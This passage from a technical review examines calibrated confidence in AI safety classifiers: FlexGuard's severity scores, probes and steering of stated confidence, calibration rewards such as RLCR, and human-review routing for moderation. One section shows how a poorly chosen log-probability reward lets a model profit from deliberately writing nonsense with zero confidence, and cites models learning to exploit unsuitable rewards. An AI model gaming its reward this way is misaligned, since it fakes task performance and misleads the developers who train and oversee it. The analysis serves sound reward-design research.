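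FlexGuard did best on both kinds of text, and its lead on prompts was large even without tuning. On replies it was 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5, or about 4%. (The paper's text says 9.64%, which doesn't match its own table.)

The comparison favours FlexGuard in several ways. The formula for token probabilities includes only "safe" and "unsafe", so for Qwen3Guard it leaves out the probability of "controversial", the label for borderline cases. Tuning also failed for at least one guard, WildGuard, whose tuned F1 on replies in the moderate setting was 54.55, exactly what a classifier would get by flagging everything. Its ordinary labels scored 77.54. Qwen3Guard's three labels did about as well as its tuned probabilities. Using the better of its two modes in each setting gives an average of 73.55 on prompts, and loose mode alone gives 77.83 on replies.

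The general-purpose models had a different disadvantage. The instructions printed in the paper give the same rule for prompts in the strict and moderate settings, and the same rule for replies in the moderate and loose settings, so GPT-5 could not have told those settings apart. Its results are therefore poor evidence against giving a classifier a written policy.

FlexGuard was also trained with the kind of rubric that defined the correct answers in FlexBench. BingoGuard was trained with a different severity scale, and its average F1 was no higher than that of Qwen3Guard's token probabilities, although its worst results were better by 1.3 points on prompts and 5.6 on replies. Grading severity may therefore make a classifier steadier across settings, but it doesn't by itself explain FlexGuard's higher averages. On public benchmarks with a single fixed line between safe and unsafe, FlexGuard's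 average F1 for prompts was 84.02, the same as Qwen3Guard's in loose mode and slightly below BingoGuard's 84.36. Most of FlexGuard's advantage on prompts appears only when the line moves, as the severity view predicts, though the shared rubric may explain some of that advantage.

### Scores that add nothing to the label

In an ablation, Ding and colleagues trained versions of FlexGuard with parts of the method missing. One version learned only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and the researchers tuned a threshold on its token probabilities. Another learned scores from 0 to 100 that the researchers drew at random, averaging 20 for texts labelled safe and 80 for texts labelled unsafe. Two texts labelled unsafe might get 71 and 88 by chance, so although the scores look graded, they contain no information beyond the label.

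| Training targets | Prompts, average | Prompts, worst | Replies, average | Replies, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 64.31 | 59.49 | 64.60 | 56.17 |
| Random scores around the label | 64.55 | 51.87 | 58.52 | 46.74 |
| Rubric scores, adjusted to the label | 77.85 | 72.33 | 77.67 | 74.09 |
| Full FlexGuard | 81.78 | 78.26 | 80.29 | 75.81 |

Random scores barely changed the average on prompts and lowered the worst result by almost eight points. On replies, they lowered both figures. Adjusted rubric scores raised the average by more than 13 points on both kinds of text. Reinforcement learning added a further 2.6 to 3.9 points, but only when it rewarded the score. When it rewarded the category alone, the average on prompts fell to 69.69.

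(The table leaves out rubric scores without the adjustment, because the paper gives that version an average of 66.96 on prompts and a worst result of 73.14, which is impossible. On replies it reached 75.28 and 72.75, so the rubric was already responsible for most of the gain there.)

A wider range of numbers therefore doesn't improve a classifier unless the numbers contain information the label lacks. The same should hold for certainty, so a developer who trains a model to write "high" or "low" needs targets that record real differences in how often its verdicts are wrong. The ablation doesn't show that severity is a better target than certainty, because it included no version trained on error rates or on the share of annotators who called a text unsafe. The rubric versions may also have gained from the larger model's written reasoning, which random scores don't include.

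### Certainty inside a severity score

FlexGuard's score isn't a pure measure of severity either. The rubric for prompts adds points for clear intent and subtracts them for vague wording. It places vague requests in the moderate tier, which the loose setting allows. Another instruction requires the larger model to assign the higher risk level when wording is ambiguous, so the same vagueness can push a score down or up. The stage message might get 50 under these rules, and an operator couldn't distinguish it from a text that is certainly of moderate severity.

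The rubric also asks the larger model for its confidence, from 0 to 1. FlexGuard itself outputs only the category and the risk score. Ding and colleagues could have used the severity and confidence scores to build a model that grades the two separately. They report no test of whether the confidence scores were accurate, which would be interesting to know.

A classifier could also report a probability for each tier. For the stage message it might give 70% to benign and 30% to extreme, and for the insult nearly 100% to low. Adding up the probabilities of the tiers above a platform's threshold would give the chance that a text violates that platform's policy. FlexGuard's token probabilities may not work well for this, because the model generates reasoning before the score, and reasoning tends to push token probabilities towards 0 or 1. The tier probabilities could instead be estimated from repeated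 runs. Ding and colleagues ran each test three times, which is enough for a first look at how much an ambiguous text's score varies, but they published only the average F1.

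## What stated confidence tracks inside a model, and whether training improves it

When a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, its activations may contain no signal that distinguishes the answer from a right one, or they may contain a signal that the stated number doesn't reflect. If there is no signal, training the model to state better numbers can do little except lower them all. If there is one, a developer can try to make the stated number reflect it, or read the signal directly from the activations.

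### Looking for accuracy and confidence in the activations

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both actual accuracy and stated confidence inside open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the model only to solve a problem in one prompt, and only how likely it was to solve it in another. They measured accuracy as the share of 50 attempts at each question that the model got right. They then trained two linear probes, one to predict this accuracy and the other to predict stated confidence, on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

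A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine measures how closely two directions $u$ and $v$ agree:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it writes its confidence as a number.

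The low cosine is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because two probes can have a cosine of zero and still give the same output. This can happen when two numbers in the activations always rise and fall together, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. The cosine also depends on how the directions are calculated. It reached 0.26 in one layer when Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations on low-accuracy questions from those on high-accuracy ones, and did the same for confidence. Comparing the outputs gives better evidence. The accuracy probe did fairly well, while the same model's stated confidence on maths problems had an ECE of 36 points.

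When one prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the cosine between these averaged directions fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their prompt asks for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request itself must have caused the change. A safety classifier might give better confidence estimates if asked for them in a separate request, though nobody has tested this explanation on safety verdicts.

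### Steering the stated number

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's output by adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence with 11 different notes, some encouraging caution and others certainty. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence, then averaged these differences across questions. Adding the resulting direction raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% to as much as 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to as little as 23%.

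They then set the steering strength separately for each question so that the stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's estimate. ECE on maths problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

This supports the idea that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but steering is an indirect way to get a calibrated score. The steered number is essentially the probe's estimate, written out by the model. An operator who can steer a model can also read that estimate directly, without generating the 50 steered replies per question that Miao and Ungar averaged. They don't report the probe's own ECE, so it isn't clear whether steering improved on the probe's calibration.

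### Confidence and the decision to decline

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's confidence affects what it does. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, answered 1,000 trivia questions with four options each. The researchers recorded token-probability confidence, then showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale. Later they repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline.

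GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the rest correctly, compared with 64% when it had to answer all of them. The confidence measured earlier from its token probabilities predicted which questions it would decline much better than their difficulty or topic did. The researchers then steered Gemma between the activations typical of low and high confidence, which changed how often it declined, from 66.5% of questions at the low end to 7.0% at the high end.

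Stated confidence and token-probability confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models it helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for token probabilities. Probes on Gemma's activations just before the answer could predict both measures, and much of what they predicted about one was unrelated to the other. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe the two as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. Stated confidence contains information that token probability doesn't, but the study doesn't show that this information helps find errors.

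The same activations predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of token-probability confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's activations contain good information about correctness that its stated confidence merely fails to report. The tasks may explain some of the difference from Miao and Ungar's results. Miao and Ungar predicted average success over 50 attempts, which depends heavily on how hard a question is, while Kumaran and colleagues predicted whether one answer to an obscure question was right. Other trivia results are closer to Miao and Ungar's. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), probes on Gemma 3 4B had AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.84, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. Activations can therefore contain more information about correctness than stated confidence does,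 but how much more varies a lot, and none of these studies measured it for safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold literally. When its confidence, measured from token probabilities, was 80%, it still declined about half the time under a stated threshold of 46%. An instruction to "flag only if at least 90% certain" would therefore probably change a classifier's behaviour, but not create a cutoff at 90%.

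### Why certainty may be the default

A model can also be overconfident because it expresses certainty by default. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this on Qwen3-4B with 450 short stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the model should say that the pencil might be in the blue box.

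When a story didn't settle the question, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time if it could use a word such as "might", 27% if it could answer "I don't know", and 80% if it gave a score from 1 to 5. Any score below 5 counted as uncertain. The 80% may be too high because that prompt asked for a score without an answer, so a 5 could mean the model was sure that the story didn't settle the question.

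The researchers used transcoders to find the cause. Transcoders approximate part of a model's computation with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers found a small group of features that pushed the model towards "might" or "could", but no such group for certainty. Suppressing the 20 strongest uncertainty features cut correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero, while suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features changed nothing.

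Tripling the strength of the uncertainty features corrected about 94% of the errors in wording and 30 of 82 errors with "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 errors with scores. On the score errors, the model already gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95. In this small model, the same internal signal of uncertainty affected words much more easily than numbers. This gives some reason to try "high" and "low" before a numerical scale, though the study tested only one model, without written reasoning, and included no safety tasks.

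### A reward for honest confidence

Training can make overconfidence worse. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a different reward, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, it earns

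$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

If a model states confidence $q$ in an answer whose chance of being right is $p$, its average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when the stated confidence matches that chance ($q = p$), and it then equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

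A different penalty can reward deliberate mistakes. Suppose the developer replaces the Brier penalty with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule. A model with a 30% chance of being right then gets an expected reward of $0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx -0.31$ if it tries to answer correctly and states 30% confidence. If it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, it gets 0, because it is certain to be wrong and there is no penalty for its confidence. Nonsense gets the higher reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. With RLCR's reward, the honest attempt gets 0.09, which is more than the 0 for nonsense.

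Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other bounded penalties, provided the reward for correctness is large enough. Doubling the Brier penalty, for example, would reduce the expected reward for an honest attempt at 30% confidence to −0.12. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for proper scoring rules. At a confidence near zero, a right answer must be rewarded at least as much as a wrong one. Some unbounded penalties also meet this condition. Tan and colleagues also found that models trained with unsuitable rewards learned to exploit them selectively on real datasets.

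A safety classifier has less opportunity to do this. With only two labels, it can choose one that is certain to be wrong only if it can identify the correct one, which earns more. A developer would only need to make sure that an invalid label doesn't earn more than an attempt at the correct one.

### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. They compared RLCR with ordinary training on correctness alone, and tested both on the same kind of question and on six other datasets:

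| Training and confidence signal | ECE, same task | AUROC, same task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on the training task was almost the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% without. RLCR turned a useless stated confidence into a fairly good one, and the improvement carried over to other tasks, although the ECE on those tasks was still high at 0.21. On the training task, the ordinary model's token probability ranked answers slightly better but was poorly calibrated. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths instead, the separate classifier ranked maths answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

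Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward differently. They began with a reward for a model that should answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set by the user, then averaged that reward over all thresholds. Telling the model the threshold during training had failed, because its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold.

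After training on maths with the averaged reward, Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.902 on 100 very hard problems, compared with 0.786 after ordinary training and 0.706 for GPT-5, a far more accurate model from 2025. On obscure factual questions, which it had not been trained on, its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. Wu and colleagues call this a transferable skill, which seems fair for ranking answers, but the model's stated confidence remained far too high. It answered only 5.8% of the factual questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.341, much worse than the 0.055 it would have scored by always stating 5.8% confidence.

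In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) had the model state a confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$, as well as in its answer, $c_a$. They extended RLCR's reward with a penalty proportional to $(c_a - c_r)^2$ when the answer was right and to $c_r^2$ when it was wrong. After training on maths, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.17 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 under RLCR, and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.66. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was also lower, at 0.16 compared with 0.20, but its AUROC was 0.54 with both methods.

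The lower ECE may come partly from training that pushes stated confidence down in general. With both extra penalties at full weight, a model that is right 70% of the time gets the highest reward by stating about 58% confidence, though smaller weights reduce the gap. Lower stated confidence helps on unfamiliar questions, where models are usually overconfident, but it could make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

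### When the numbers stay bunched

Training can also improve a model's calibration on average without teaching it to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model writes, so it reinforces each number in proportion to how often the model already writes it. If the model writes 0.95 in half its responses and 0.30 in one out of a hundred, 0.30 gets a fiftieth of the reinforcement for the same advantage in reward.

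Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The training data contain equal numbers of examples at each target value. Starting from this model improved both calibration and ranking for five reinforcement-learning methods, including RLCR. Hu found similar bunching in moderation, so a safety classifier might need this step too.

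### A failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B

Cacioli's study trained a model on examples that contained almost no low confidence. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had targets close to 95%, so the model learned to write 95. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the experiment failed by the criteria he had published in advance.

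Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions in an unplanned experiment. The AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 of a measure based on token probabilities. When he shuffled the targets among the questions, it was 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from learning a format. With the real targets, the model wrote only 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it wrote 5%, and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%. Those numbers are badly calibrated, but they would be useful as "low" and "high" labels.

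Accuracy was still only 49.7%. It had dropped about as much when the training set left out the wrong answers, so they are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. A developer who adds confidence words to a guard model should therefore train it on cases it gets wrong, and check whether its labels have become less accurate.

### Training confidence on safety questions

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeConf*, trained general-purpose models to judge the safety of their own replies and state a confidence. They started from questions that came with one safe and one unsafe reply. GPT-4o mini rewrote each question in several ways and chose a reply each time. The share of rewritten questions for which it chose the safe reply became the confidence target. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B on just 570 examples and tested each model on three datasets:

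| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.138 | 0.071 | 79.1% | 86.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.162 | 0.122 | 73.1% | 81.0% |

Much of the accuracy gain came from the safety labels. Training on examples without confidence scores raised Qwen's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, from 64.8% to 76.1%. Including the scores raised it to about 82%. On the open-ended S-Eval, the scores added only 0.2 points for Qwen but 5.1 for Llama.

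Calibration may have improved because the models answered more questions correctly, rather than because they learned to judge their own certainty. On SafetyBench, Qwen's accuracy rose by 17.5 points and its ECE fell by 17.6, while Llama's accuracy rose by 8.1 points and its ECE fell by 8.5. An overconfident model would show almost exactly this pattern if it stated the same confidence as before but got more answers right. Zhang and colleagues report no AUROC, so there is no direct evidence that stated confidence became better at distinguishing correct answers from mistakes.

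The targets also mix certainty with safety. In the training examples, safe replies have confidence above 0.5 and unsafe ones below 0.5, so a model that is sure a reply is unsafe learns to write a low number. An operator would have to treat the number as a probability of safety. Because the targets came from GPT-4o mini, they measure how consistently that model chose the safe reply, rather than how often Qwen or Llama is right.

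### The missing test on guard models

None of these training studies used the kind of guard model that companies deploy. The reinforcement-learning studies covered maths and question answering, and SafeConf used general-purpose models that judged their own replies. The calibration gains reported for guards are based on probabilities, not stated confidence. Pham and colleagues trained a guard to give better token probabilities. Lek and colleagues found that LLaDA-Guard made relatively few errors with more than 90% confidence, as measured by probabilities, while Qwen3Guard made substantially more.

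Existing safety datasets already supply the right-or-wrong signal that RLCR's reward needs, so applying RLCR to a guard looks simple. However, the guard's confidence would reflect its error rates on the training mix. An operator whose traffic contains a smaller share of harmful texts than that mix would have to lower the guard's confidence in its "unsafe" verdicts.

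## Using stated certainty to decide what people review

An operator who knows how often the verdicts at each grade are wrong can use the grades to decide which verdicts a person should check. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the basic rule. Let $p$ be the chance that a verdict is right, $c_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong verdict and $c_\ell$ the cost of a review. Acting on the verdict has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$, so review is cheaper when

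$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_\ell, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If an error costs four times as much as a review, a person should check every verdict with less than a 75% chance of being right.

Misses and false alarms are usually not equally bad, as in the earlier threshold for flagging. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as having a person review a text, and a false alarm is twice as bad. Then it is best to let a text through if its probability of being harmful is below 5%, block it if the probability is above 50%, and send it for review in between. A person should therefore review a "safe" verdict with a 10% chance of being wrong, but not an "unsafe" verdict with a 40% chance of being wrong.

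### Three grades and 160 reviews

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 verdicts with three grades of confidence. An error costs 5 and a review costs 1, so review pays when the error rate is above 20%. (The figures are invented.)

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Wrong | Error rate | Net saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 35 | 5% | −0.75 |
| Medium | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |

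With no review, the 125 errors cost 625. Reviewing all the medium and low verdicts costs 300 and leaves 35 errors, for a total of 475. If the reviewers have time for only 160 verdicts, they should take all 100 low ones and 60 medium ones, for a total of 510. Reviewing 160 verdicts chosen at random would bring the total to 685, more than with no review, because only 12.5% of all verdicts are wrong.

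The grade doesn't show which 60 medium verdicts to choose. The operator could use another signal, such as how many people will see the text or how severe the harm would be.

The rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong about a share $h$ of the texts they check, a review is worthwhile only when $(1-p-h)\,c_w > c_\ell$. With $h$ at 10%, the threshold in the example rises to a 30% error rate, and the medium verdicts are no longer worth reviewing. Hu's review simulation doesn't include reviewers' mistakes, because it counted only the errors left among the automated verdicts.

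Reviewers are much scarcer on real platforms than in the example. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had people label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and found that about 0.29% were hateful. No classifier could identify these tweets reliably enough to remove them automatically. But about half of them were in the top 3.2% of tweets by classifier score, where roughly one tweet in 22 would be hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 only for a label, so it gave no such ranking.

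They then simulated a queue ordered by the classifier's score and the tweet's early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, review prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. This queue prioritizes the texts most likely to be harmful rather than the verdicts most likely to be wrong. That makes sense when even the highest-scoring texts are too uncertain to remove without human review.

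### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

Bachar and colleagues tested whether stated confidence helps choose which moderation verdicts to review. Their classifiers were general-purpose models that returned one of four codes:

| Code | Meaning | Suggested next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not fit the category | – |
| 1 | Fits the category | – |
| 2 | Evidence is missing or unclear | Senior reviewer |
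| 3 | The policy doesn't settle the case | Change to the policy, or retraining |

The ambiguous message about something left under the stage would get a 2, and a slur quoted in a history lesson might get a 3 if the policy didn't mention quotation. A single "low" rating would send both to the same queue, although a reviewer can't resolve a gap in the policy by reading the text more closely. The models used codes 2 and 3 in fewer than 5% of cases. Bachar and colleagues measured how much these codes reduced costs but didn't test whether the models chose the right reason.

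They combined the codes with the stated confidence and with measures based on token probabilities, such as the gap between the two most likely tokens. They then trained a ridge regression, a simple linear model that keeps its weights small, on labelled examples to predict whether each verdict was right. A person reviewed verdicts with a low predicted chance of being right. They compared this method with simple rules that each applied a threshold to one token-probability measure.

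The table shows the costs for some of the models, in dollars:

| Model and data | Never reviewing | Best simple rule | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, text | 127 | 132 | 38 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite, text | 127 | 122 | 77 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, text | 127 | 69 | 45 |
| gpt-4o-mini, video | 42 | 37 | 22 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, video | 42 | 32 | 30 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite, video | 42 | 80 | 45 |
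| Qwen3-32B, video | 42 | 47 | 47 |

For gpt-4o-mini on text, the trained predictor cut the cost by 71% compared with the best simple rule and sent 148 verdicts to review instead of 331. That rule was a weak baseline, since it had a higher cost than never reviewing. On video the gains were uneven, and for two of the models in the table the predictor also had a higher cost than never reviewing.

Removing stated confidence from the predictor raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, and removing the token-probability measures generally raised them more. Stated confidence therefore added information that token probabilities lacked. But the study included no rule based on stated confidence alone, so it doesn't show how well an operator would do using only "high" and "low" confidence ratings.

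### What the dollars measure

The operator would spend more than the $38, since the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The gpt-4o-mini test set contained 150 wrong verdicts, and never reviewing cost $127, so each error cost about $0.85. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 of that, or about $0.54.

The total is lower because their formula subtracts the cost of every error that a reviewer catches. A caught error already adds nothing to the operator's losses, so the formula counts the benefit twice. Adding up only the costs of reviews and remaining errors gives roughly $120 for the trained predictor and $210 for the simple rule, compared with $127 for never reviewing. The predictor still costs far less than the simple rule, but only slightly less than having no reviewers.

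This happens because reviews cost so much in the study. At a cost ratio of 0.64, a review is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. About 70% of the verdicts that the predictor sent to review were wrong, compared with about a third of those chosen by the simple rule.

Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on the revenue lost when customers leave. The harm to other people from a threat or instructions for a weapon could be far larger, which would make many more reviews worthwhile. They also report results for other ratios of review cost to error cost, but these don't fit their formula, under which the relative cost at a fixed threshold can only rise as reviews get more expensive. For gpt-4o-mini, the reported relative cost is 78 at a ratio of 0.4, 38 at 0.64 and 178 at 0.9.

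The predictor needs labelled data too, about 3,500 training examples for text and 800 for video. An operator with that many examples could also measure the error rate for each confidence word, which is all the basic review rule requires.

### The same threshold on different tasks

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 with Jev and with Laya, a similar open-source model. Both models return confidence as a separate field rather than writing it out. The threshold would be right if the confidence were calibrated and making an error were five times as bad as having a person review an item.

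| Task | Model | Accuracy, all verdicts | Share at 0.8 or above | Accuracy of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Bluesky posts | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Offensive tweets | Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Offensive posts, HateXplain | Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| Reddit rule violations | Jev | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Unsafe Bluesky posts | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |

Jev's confident verdicts were more accurate than its verdicts overall on every task. But on the Reddit task, where it had to name the rule that a comment broke, nearly a third of the verdicts at 0.8 or above were wrong. An operator who reused the Bluesky threshold on Reddit without testing it would automate far too many verdicts. Laya's confident verdicts on the Bluesky posts were slightly less accurate than its verdicts on those posts overall, so its confidence did not help in choosing which verdicts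 to automate.

### Letting the model decide when to ask

An operator could skip the threshold and let the model decide when to pass a case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models this way on tasks that included judging whether Wikipedia comments were toxic. Each model made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most tests, the prompt also included a statistic on the likely accuracy of predictions in similar cases.

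All the models escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher, but the accuracy at which they escalated half the time varied greatly. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two models, the estimated threshold was above 100%, which means they would usually escalate even if they were certain to be right. Model size didn't predict the threshold. When accuracy wasn't stated, the models' escalation rates implied that they overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

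The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs worked best when the model also reasoned. In a safety classifier, however, written reasoning could do more harm than good, because Bachar and colleagues found that it inflated confidence in moderation tasks.

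DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got even better results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on a task it had not trained on. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time on the two tasks tested. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

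The model had therefore learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate its own accuracy. An operator can do the arithmetic in one line of code, so it seems better to have the classifier report a grade and let a program apply the threshold, which the operator can then change without retraining the model.

### What reviewers do with a displayed grade

No published study seems to have tested how professional moderators respond to confidence words shown beside a classifier's verdicts. The closest experiment is on fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid online raters and an AI system to judge 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with the most common one.

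The AI was right 87.7% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so it may be slightly smaller on new ones.

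They also tested what to show the raters. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's judgement and a line such as "low (65%)" produced no significant gain. The raters did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, relying on it too much even though the display described its confidence as low.

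Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with a majority vote of raters who saw only the evidence. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised raters working without help brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, judgement and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

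Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran another fact-checking experiment and reached a partly different conclusion. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its prediction on the uncertain ones. Both studies support using confidence to choose which cases people review. Their results differ on whether reviewers should see the AI's answer, so an operator would have to test this with its own reviewers.

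More detailed confidence displays don't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight medical questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the argument or for each word.

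| Display | Agreed with the chatbot | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

The score the model stated for its whole answer is the display most like a confidence word beside a verdict. It made people less sure of their own answers but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the chatbot. Scores for each step led people to search the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%, perhaps because the display felt like a check in itself. No display significantly changed accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, also found that the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched their answers.

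People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated score if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants guessed from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was right, and learned the result immediately. With an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten of 50. The task was easy because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Moderators seldom learn immediately whether a verdict was right.

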